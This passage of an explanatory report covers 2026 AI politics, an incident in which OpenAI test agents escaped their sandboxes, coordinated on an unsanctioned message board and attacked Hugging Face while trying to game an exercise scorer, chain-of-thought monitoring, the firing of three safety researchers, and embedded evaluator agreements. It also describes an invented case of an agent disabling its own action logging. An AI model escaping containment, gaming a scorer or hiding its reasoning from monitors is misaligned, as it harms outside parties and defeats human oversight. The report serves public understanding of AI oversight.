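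Public First, the main network on the other side, supports stricter regulation. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to it in February 2026, and NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* names Dario Amodei as another funder. Meta set up its own committees to back friendly candidates for state office. State legislators had written most of America's AI laws. The New York Times reported that Meta had committed about $65 million to these committees by February 2026.

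NDTV Profit gives these figures for the two networks that fought over Congress, with two of Leading the Future's races still undecided:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 | 10 |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with Public First's 59%, but many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. It did badly where the result was in doubt. UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham* reports that its committee for Republicans and a closely linked group spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina. She lost a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two Republicans whom Leading the Future backed for House seats in Montana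 and North Carolina also lost.

Voters' dislike of AI contributed to these defeats, but it is hard to say how much. In an NBC exit poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger over data centres had helped Democrats, who won control of Congress. But Republicans were losing across the country, and several whom Public First supported also lost.

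The networks' clearest contest was the June Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent $15 million to help him. Bores lost despite the larger spending on his behalf, so neither side can easily claim that its spending decided the race.

The spending may still affect how legislators behave. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that Leading the Future wanted to "intimidate" legislators into not "sticking their necks out on AI safety", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. A state legislator watching the Bores race would learn that writing an AI law can attract $8 million in hostile advertising. But Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law, both won seats in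 Congress with Public First's support.

Both networks spent most of their money in primaries, where fewer people vote and advertising makes more difference. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how they then pulled back as the public mood became clear. Brockman reportedly backed out of giving a further $25 million in September. His donations were his own, not OpenAI's, but an employee who wants stricter laws might reasonably wonder how the company's president would react to that view.

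### China and "regulatory capture"

Leading the Future told voters that its opponents endangered America's lead in AI. It described them as a "vast force" that wanted to slow AI down, keep American workers from benefiting from that lead and create a "patchwork" of state laws. When it announced its campaign against Bores, it said laws like his would help China win the AI race.

This argument addresses whom a criticism might help rather than whether it is right. It would be a serious objection to a law that made developers much slower. But New York and California mainly required developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, which costs little for a company that spends billions on computing power. Fifty contradictory state laws would be a greater burden, but a federal law with similar requirements would solve that problem, and Anthropic has said it would prefer one.

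Regulatory capture happens when companies shape regulation to their own advantage, often by supporting rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that SB 53 wasn't aimed at start-ups, since it exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main requirements. He added that Anthropic had given up revenue by refusing to sell to Chinese-controlled companies.

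His reply answers the charge about start-ups but doesn't rule out an advantage over large rivals. Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, so the law added less work for it than for a large rival that had published little. A fair test of capture is whether a proposed rule burdens the company's competitors more than the company itself. By that test, SB 53 gives Anthropic a small advantage. OpenAI's proposed exemption would have given OpenAI a larger one, because it would have excused developers that had signed certain agreements, as OpenAI had, and left the rest with every obligation.

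A company can also gain from a rule that is good for everyone, as a careful restaurant gains from hygiene inspections. Sacks's accusation was a reason to examine Anthropic's proposals closely, but it didn't show that the proposals were bad or that the dangers were invented.

### Where companies gave ground

Developers have sometimes accepted outside rules and criticism without resisting. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the European code of practice in 2025. xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty. OpenAI also lets the American and British governments' AI institutes test its models.

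Companies have funded outside research. In December 2023 OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for academics, nonprofits and others working on the control of very advanced AI. The money helps people who might later criticize the company's models. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI tolerates criticism, because a funder chooses whom to support, and researchers who want another grant have a reason to be tactful.

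Some companies changed their products within days. In April 2025 users complained that an update had made ChatGPT flatter them and agree with almost anything, and OpenAI withdrew it less than a week after release. That August, Reuters asked Meta about internal rules that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed the passages. Users had seen ChatGPT's flattery themselves and Reuters had Meta's document, and both companies gave up little by making the changes. Encode and The Midas Project were asking OpenAI to give up much more by leaving a charity in charge of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

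## July to October 2026: Staff warnings, the call to slow down and three dismissals

In 2025 OpenAI's most visible opponents were small nonprofits that relied on insiders for information, but in the summer of 2026 many insiders spoke up themselves. That July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into another company during a test. More than a thousand employees of AI companies then called for slower development, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said they agreed. Less than three weeks after OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he agreed, the company dismissed three of its safety researchers.

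### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI used a series of hacking exercises called ExploitGym to test how well its newest agents could find and exploit software flaws. It switched off the safeguards it builds into its products and relied on sandboxes, isolated environments meant to cut each agent off from the internet and from the other agents. The agents escaped the sandboxes and traded methods on a message board that OpenAI hadn't sanctioned. Without being told to, they also attacked Hugging Face, a company that stores AI models and data for developers.

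OpenAI let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. According to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*, they found that about 1,200 agents had sent some 70,000 messages and files on the board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt (2026) wrote in a summary of the findings that within four hours the agents discovered a general way to cheat on the exercises. They then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept their cheating, and the break-in at Hugging Face was part of that effort.

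The investigators had too little time to read the records themselves. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reported that they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack, and weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained to OpenAI that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for publishing the records. The investigators' counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than their account of why the agents acted, which depends more on how the model interpreted the records.

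### Warnings before the attack

Months earlier, two OpenAI employees had emailed senior executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible for OpenAI to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI took no extra precautions afterward. The New York Times, which saw the messages, reported on them in an article that also ran in DT Next as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*.

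The two employees had the relevant information and raised it with people who could act on it. But those people were also trying to meet a release date that better monitoring might have delayed. Ines's complaint in the invented case failed for the same reason when it reached the head of product.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company took all security concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. A large company receives many warnings, and the public mostly hears about the ones that come true. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, hasn't published the full messages, so readers can't judge how specific they were.

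OpenAI had other warning signs. Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that an internal team noticed in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. Earlier that month, OpenAI's agents had hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe Hugging Face's servers, according to an independent researcher's findings in The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

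At the end of October OpenAI also announced that its new monitors, when run on records of the attack, flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead. This test probably exaggerates how well a monitor would have worked in July, because engineers who build one after an attack know what it has to catch. The result still supports the two employees' view that OpenAI could have done more.

### Older complaints about security

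Staff had been complaining about OpenAI's security since before the company launched ChatGPT, according to five people who spoke to Reuters for an article in The Indian Express. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Some employees took their concerns to executives and directors and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with rivals than about security. In 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about foreign spies titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He later said the memo had contributed to his dismissal.

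OpenAI replied that it was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that it invested heavily in security. It said it kept its most sensitive work, including model weights, apart from its main code repository. In August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to one of the Reuters sources. In late October, a start-up said it had broken into Anthropic's systems and accessed staff discussions about Anthropic's models.

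Outside researchers sometimes found OpenAI hard to persuade. In July, the security company Hacktron showed it could get into some of OpenAI's internal systems. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of information security, wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone so far to prove their point. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500.

The critics of OpenAI's security wanted fewer people to see its secrets, while many safety researchers wanted outsiders to see more of how it built and tested its models. Both groups had good reasons. But a company that tightens control over information makes it harder for its safety staff to work with outsiders, unless it tells the staff clearly what they may share.

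### The call to slow down

In July, after the attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing". She and two colleagues later said 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI.

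Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter two years earlier, all of them anonymously. Having many signatories protects each of them, because a company can easily dismiss one critic but would damage itself by dismissing hundreds. The new signatories also had a financial reason to stay silent. The 2023 letter demanding Altman's return had helped to protect the value of employees' shares, whereas a slowdown might reduce it. That makes the 2026 letter better evidence of what its signatories believed. But they were asking for an international effort, so they could sign and still oppose any delay that affected only their own company.

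Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, took a bigger risk by resigning publicly in early September, after METR's report on the attack gave him what he called a "holy s—" moment. He warned that some AI researchers thought their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. By NDTV's account, he left before his equity had vested. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that his warning spread widely and caught lawmakers' attention. A resignation can't show that the danger is real, but Coxon lost money by leaving and had worked at the company that claims to be the most careful.

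On 12 September, within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps:

1. Developers should admit embedded evaluators from outside organisations.
2. The industry should coordinate how fast it advances.
3. Governments should cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk posted that "Dario is right". According to ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg suggested the industry didn't need to slow down together and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Trump rejected new guardrails for AI. Axios quoted him as saying the only one needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president.

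### What the leaders conceded

Developers had long justified building transformative AI by saying that someone would build it anyway. Amodei and Altman could still believe that in September 2026, but by calling for a slower pace they accepted that people can choose how fast AI arrives, as Katja Grace had argued in 2022. They can no longer tell an employee who asks for a delay that nobody controls the pace. They would have to argue that this particular delay would achieve nothing, and the employee could answer with evidence.

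The belief persisted that no careful company should slow down alone. Anthropic's unconditional commitment lets outsiders watch its work but doesn't require the company to slow down. The steps that would slow development depend on rivals and governments, and Zuckerberg and Trump had already shown little interest in those steps. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also need the government's help to avoid breaking competition law.

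Armstrong and colleagues' model of the AI race gives this position some support. In the model, a team that is careful alone almost never wins, but teams keep their chances of winning if they all become more careful by the same amount. However, every company could use the same reasoning to favour a slowdown indefinitely while waiting for the others. Leaders who sincerely want a slowdown could say in advance what they would stop doing and which rivals would have to match them. OpenAI paused some training and shelved a model that summer and autumn, but only after its agents had attacked other organisations.

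### Reading a model's reasoning

Wang and two colleagues, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, also wanted developers to agree on a limit to how they design models. The limit concerned chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in late 2024. Such a model works through a problem in writing, on a kind of scratchpad, before it answers. Suppose an agent has to repair a program until it passes a test. The finished program may look fine, but the agent may have written on the scratchpad that the test uses only one input and that it can store the right answer for that input. A monitor, often a second AI model, can spot the note and alert a person before anyone uses the program. Investigators of the Hugging Face attack read such scratchpads, and in one an agent had written "We should obey collective".

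The method works only if the scratchpad reflects what the model is doing. A model can leave things out, and developers who punish it for bad reasoning may teach it to write innocent-looking notes instead. New designs can also let a model reason more in its internal numbers and less in words. Balesni described this as making AIs "much better at thinking inside their heads" in a Wall Street Journal report that also ran in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

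Such a design might make a model faster or more capable, so a company that rejected it alone could lose customers to competitors. If every developer rejected it, none would face that risk and all would keep a way to catch misbehaviour. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on the subject with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid opaque designs, and by August Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

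An agreement of this kind would be hard to write, because companies would have to define how much hidden reasoning is too much and give up some useful designs. It would be harder to enforce, because they would have to check that rivals were complying, and a model's design is among a developer's most closely guarded secrets. When Anthropic gave METR's staff wide access that autumn, it told its employees not to share model designs with them. Korbak and Balesni's work therefore required a lot of contact with outsiders about a subject on which OpenAI especially feared leaks.

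### From the leak to the dismissals

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's latest model, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused" and said he wanted to prevent a race towards designs that nobody could monitor.

Within weeks OpenAI told staff that it was investigating the leak. Its security team called in Korbak, Balesni and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected source of the leak and asked to see the researchers' messages to him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. They found that some of the three had set their messages to him to disappear.

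There were innocent reasons for the contact. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation, which Greenblatt was working on. He says he wrote to Greenblatt on Signal and on OpenAI's own Slack. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about limits on designs, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it.

About a week after the phone checks, OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and dismissed them. The news was public by 1 October. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of "firing the very people hired to keep us safe".

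The two sides agree on more than their public statements might suggest:

| Matter | Not in dispute | In dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The leak | The Information published details about Astra | Whether the three gave any outsider confidential information |
| Signal | Korbak and Balesni used it to write to Greenblatt | Whether this broke the rules as staff understood them |
| METR | OpenAI assigned Korbak to work with it | Whether he did so improperly |
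| An executive's email | Wang had access for work, and OpenAI doesn't object to the access itself | Whether she misused it |
| The dismissals | OpenAI has not published its evidence | Whether it was punishing criticism |

Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and OpenAI has not publicly named any of the three as the source. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not approved Signal but that using the app wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak called disappearing messages a "basic security best practice".

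According to Wang, OpenAI said it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing the executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox mixed with her own. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake in September and told the executive within minutes. OpenAI's technical records could show how often she had opened such messages, but the company hasn't released them.

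### The October letter and OpenAI's answer

On 8 October the three published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and two of its advisory bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, said they had followed the company's norms as they stood at the time and that they had not been the source of the leak. They had heard rumours about a shared board-level memo, but nobody at OpenAI had ever raised it with them. They made three recommendations:

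1. Keep the promise to embed outside evaluators, and don't use the dismissals as a reason to back away from it.
2. Preserve the ability to monitor frontier models, and don't adopt designs that weaken it further while safety depends on it.
3. Protect open discussion between OpenAI's researchers and outside safety organisations, and set out clearly how staff may work with those organisations.

OpenAI answered the next day in a note from its research leaders, which Financial Express reproduced in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the investigation had found a serious breach of trust beyond anything in the letter. They denied that OpenAI had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and promised to forgive mistakes staff made in good faith. In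 a statement to NPR, whose article KJZZ carried, the company said the three had broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with outside evaluators.

The research leaders had a reason not to publish personal details about former colleagues. But the three say they never received a written explanation, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them directly. A private letter would have protected their privacy and given them a specific allegation to respond to.

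The research leaders said they agreed with the recommendations, but they committed OpenAI to less than the three had asked for. They promised to embed evaluators. They accepted that preserving monitoring required a commitment from the whole industry, "including from OpenAI", but didn't name any design that OpenAI would reject. They said they welcomed debate but didn't set out the rules on outside contacts that the three wanted.

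The researchers had feared that OpenAI would cut off METR, but in November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi judged that the terms fell short of Altman's September promise.

The three had written to the Safety and Security Committee, but the company's managers gave the public answer, defending their own decision. The committee is not known to have replied or to have asked for the evidence behind the dismissals.

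### What the evidence shows about motive

Korbak believes OpenAI dismissed him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. OpenAI says it dismissed him for mishandling information. Either account could be true, or both could be partly true, as with Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024.

The way OpenAI searched for the leak could explain why all three dismissed employees were outspoken about safety, which otherwise looks suspicious. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 employees knew about Astra's design and 10 of them were outspoken about safety. If OpenAI had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three were outspoken would be 1.2%. But an investigator who suspected a leak through an outside safety researcher would start with the employees who talked to outside safety researchers. If there were 12 of these, including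 all 10 outspoken employees, and OpenAI picked three of them at random, the chance would be 55%, even if the investigator didn't care about their opinions.

Other evidence favours OpenAI. The Information's article described a real concern for a company that guards its designs closely, and OpenAI had begun to tighten its security in August. Pachocki shared the researchers' worry about opaque designs. Hundreds of OpenAI employees had signed the pacing letter, and there is no public evidence that the company dismissed anyone simply for signing it.

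The case for retaliation rests partly on how OpenAI handled the dismissals. The researchers say it gave its reasons orally and without details. Korbak said OpenAI faulted how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he wrote in a post that appeared in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He had also argued inside the company that METR needed more access, while Mia Glaese, the vice president for research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property. That disagreement could have made managers resent him, but it could also have made them sincerely worried about what he was sharing.

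Wang wrote that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. Aschenbrenner's case was similar in some ways, but two disputed cases are too few to prove a pattern.

The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed three people who had raised safety concerns, and the company hasn't given outsiders enough information to check its reasons. The best test would be how it treated other employees who used Signal with outsiders or opened a message by mistake. OpenAI had questioned more people than the three it is known to have dismissed, so it may already have records of such cases.

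### Questions from Congress

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Casar, asked for some of this information on 29 October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reported that the members sent Altman 11 sets of questions. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

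The lawmakers asked Altman to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They also brought up the two employees' warnings about monitoring, which OpenAI had not mentioned when it answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August.

They set a deadline of 13 November, but no reply from OpenAI is publicly known. As members of the minority party, they could not force one. Democrats won control of the House that month, so from January 2027 they will chair committees that can demand documents and testimony. Whether the law protected the three depends partly on the fact that they had talked to private organisations and not to a regulator.

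### The effect on staff who remained

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But staff had reason to be more cautious even if OpenAI acted in good faith, because they couldn't see what the three dismissed employees had done wrong.

An employee might notice that an agent has started to hide its reasoning, and have a colleague at METR who could help her understand why. If OpenAI had announced that it dismissed someone for selling a secret, she could ask that colleague without fear. But she knows only that three people who worked with outsiders lost their jobs and that OpenAI won't say exactly why. She may decide not to contact METR, although OpenAI might not have objected.

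The phone checks could have a similar effect. An employee's phone may hold messages to a lawyer, a journalist or a regulator about matters unrelated to a leak. She could refuse to unlock it, but her employer might treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. After September, some employees may therefore avoid writing to such people.

OpenAI's promise to forgive honest mistakes probably reassured some people, and its staff could still criticise it internally. But under such a promise, managers decide which mistakes are honest. Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may talk to auditors. An employee who knows that Signal is forbidden can use Slack instead of saying nothing. OpenAI can read its staff's Slack messages, so she would also need an approved way to speak to an auditor in private.

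## September to November 2026: Outside evaluators inside the companies

Before the Hugging Face attack, outside evaluators mostly tested finished or nearly finished models. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI gave it remote access to the final model and to a version without guardrails. OpenAI also let METR read the model's raw reasoning and answered some written questions. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve what METR published.

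Such a test shows what a model can do, but the evaluator depends on the company for nearly everything else. For example, OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before launch, but the British government's AI Security Institute couldn't run the tests it needed to confirm the fix, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

An embedded evaluator can also look at training records and incident reports, ask staff what happened, and check whether the company follows its own safety policy. Someone who only tested Claude from outside could not have learned, for example, that Anthropic once finished a set of evaluations three days late.

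### Six days at OpenAI

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders some of this access. On 29 July, OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry would cover and added the question of whether the design of the hacking exercises had contributed to the attack.

The investigation's scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, and how the agents' behaviour had arisen in training. METR had argued the day before that a full inquiry should try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. It accepted that this could take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported.

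Wijk and colleagues could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. It also gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000, to help analyse the records. They spoke in some depth to nine researchers but could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use either.

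They needed that help because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. Tokens are the word fragments that models process, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 words, which would take a person about 50 hours to read. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were only a million tokens long, one person would need 65,000 hours to read them all, or more than 30 working years.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published findings, except a broad description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators noted in particular that OpenAI had withheld, as intellectual property, some context about how it had trained and used the main model. They said that, apart from the removals they noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

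That removal matters because training may help explain the attack. One researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might be why they followed one another's instructions. The removal left readers with a lot of information about what the agents did, but not enough to judge how far OpenAI's training was responsible. Still, OpenAI had planned for a two-day visit and invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps in their data, which suggests it was not trying to hide the facts.

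### What Amodei and Altman promised

Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators in September, with what thezvi called "employee-level access". Altman promised his evaluators "employee-like access", as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

An ordinary employee usually doesn't need a manager's permission to read shared documents, follow discussions on Slack or ask a colleague what went wrong. But employees don't see everything, and they can't publish what they learn. The promises therefore didn't settle which employees the evaluators would resemble or what the evaluators could tell the public, and both had to be negotiated.

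Both companies first sought considerable control over publication because they feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had become more open over time. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and disclose any limits on access.

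### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. It gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff may share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

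METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Evaluators must also be independent, so they can't hold Anthropic's shares or take its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

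These terms apply only to the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at this level. It is reviewing what Anthropic says about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report.

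Anthropic compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. METR is freer to disclose its findings than bank examiners, who normally keep theirs confidential. But banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and no law requires it to keep METR there.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, security consultant Jacob Krell objected that large banks have whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Each evaluator would have to cover the work of nearly 900 employees. METR's team must choose what to examine, so a clean report will be reassuring only about the areas it covers.

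### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI models. Each has a narrower task at OpenAI than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo is sending a team of six to find out whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. The team will assess four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting OpenAI's intentions, that demanding tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal any attempt.

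METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

According to its website, METR accepts no payment from AI companies but uses large amounts of computing that they provide for free. OpenAI has not announced what it pays the other three. According to Stan Ventures, OpenAI said in 2025 that it compensated outside assessors with money or subsidised computing and never linked payment to the results.

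| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo | OpenAI and METR | OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI and Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date announced | Four months | Not announced | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in 2027 | Not announced |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Covert subversion by models | One training run; a study of monitoring is under discussion | OpenAI's alignment tests | Models during training |
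| Internal messages | Not specified | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack | No Slack |
| Staff they may speak to | Staff may share as with colleagues, within the exclusions | Approved staff; others after telling OpenAI | Not announced | Approved researchers | Not announced |
| Who may redact | Anthropic, in narrow categories | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI, for confidential information |
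| What they may publish | Their own assessments, without approval | Two reports | Findings after redaction | Findings, but not on internal-only models | Some findings |
| Who pays | METR's donors; free computing from AI companies | Not announced | METR's donors; free computing from AI companies | Not announced | Not announced |

### From a conversation to a report

Apollo's terms are the most detailed that OpenAI's evaluators have published. An invented case shows how they could affect a finding.

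Priya works on Apollo's team and is checking whether OpenAI's models have tried to subvert safeguards during internal use. An OpenAI engineer, Marek, tells her that in October an agent switched off the software that recorded its actions, and that his team logged this as an ordinary fault.

Marek isn't on OpenAI's list of approved employees, so Priya must involve the company before they can discuss it properly. OpenAI then knows who approached her. Marek may decide to say no more, especially as OpenAI has recently dismissed three people who worked with outsiders.

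Priya can't publish what Marek told her unless she establishes it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. To establish it herself, she needs the fault report or a record of what the agent did. But OpenAI gives Apollo only selected records, including behaviour that its monitors flagged, and the monitors may not have flagged an agent that switched off the recording. If OpenAI gives her a file that establishes what Marek said, she can publish the finding. OpenAI may still ask her to remove confidential details, even if they are evidence for her conclusion, but it may not ask for removals simply because the finding is unfavourable.

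If OpenAI doesn't give her the file, she asks for an attestation, which it can refuse. If it does, she can report the refusal and explain how it limits her conclusions, but she can't describe the incident, so readers won't know whether OpenAI refused to confirm a serious failure or a rumour.

The rule has a sensible purpose, because Marek might have misunderstood what he saw, and a published rumour could unfairly damage OpenAI. But Apollo could prevent that by publishing his account as unconfirmed, alongside the company's reply. OpenAI could also agree to give a reason whenever it refuses an attestation. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on incidents, so METR could apparently publish an unconfirmed account as long as the account included nothing from the redacted categories.

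### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Several researchers said OpenAI's agreements fell far short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's Slack. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

Mikita Balesni, one of the three dismissed researchers, said that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate after Altman's promise, and "nobody had a good answer". Tomek Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back" (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

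OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that its assessment with METR was narrower than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI could set different terms for each evaluator and often approve the individual researchers. More seriously, as thezvi pointed out, none of the four assessments tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, though checking this is one of the main reasons to have evaluators inside a company.

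OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list, and can request statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the evaluators would have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

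OpenAI is right that standards are missing. Its May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators deals with matters such as how hard to attack a model's safeguards. But the missing standards don't explain why OpenAI offered less than Altman had promised. It could have copied much of Anthropic's agreement with METR, which was then a month old.

The November terms were still better than those OpenAI had offered earlier in the year. In June its lawyers had to approve METR's whole post, and in August it could redact anything that wasn't already public. Apollo's terms rule out redactions made only because a finding is unfavourable. If later assessments last longer and cover OpenAI's compliance with its own policies, the company's reply will look much stronger.

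### The case for keeping secrets

Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators see. A design that makes a model cheaper to train could be worth billions of dollars to a competitor. METR works with several competing companies at once, so an evaluator could reveal something by accident.

Attackers also target evaluators. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents at the organization in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's internet-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. To limit such risks, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and keeps the most sensitive material from most of its staff (METR, 2026).

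These concerns justify careful handling more than a ban on reading Slack. Companies already trust thousands of employees with secrets, and they can give evaluators the same laptops, contracts and security checks. They can also let evaluators see secrets but forbid them to publish what they see.

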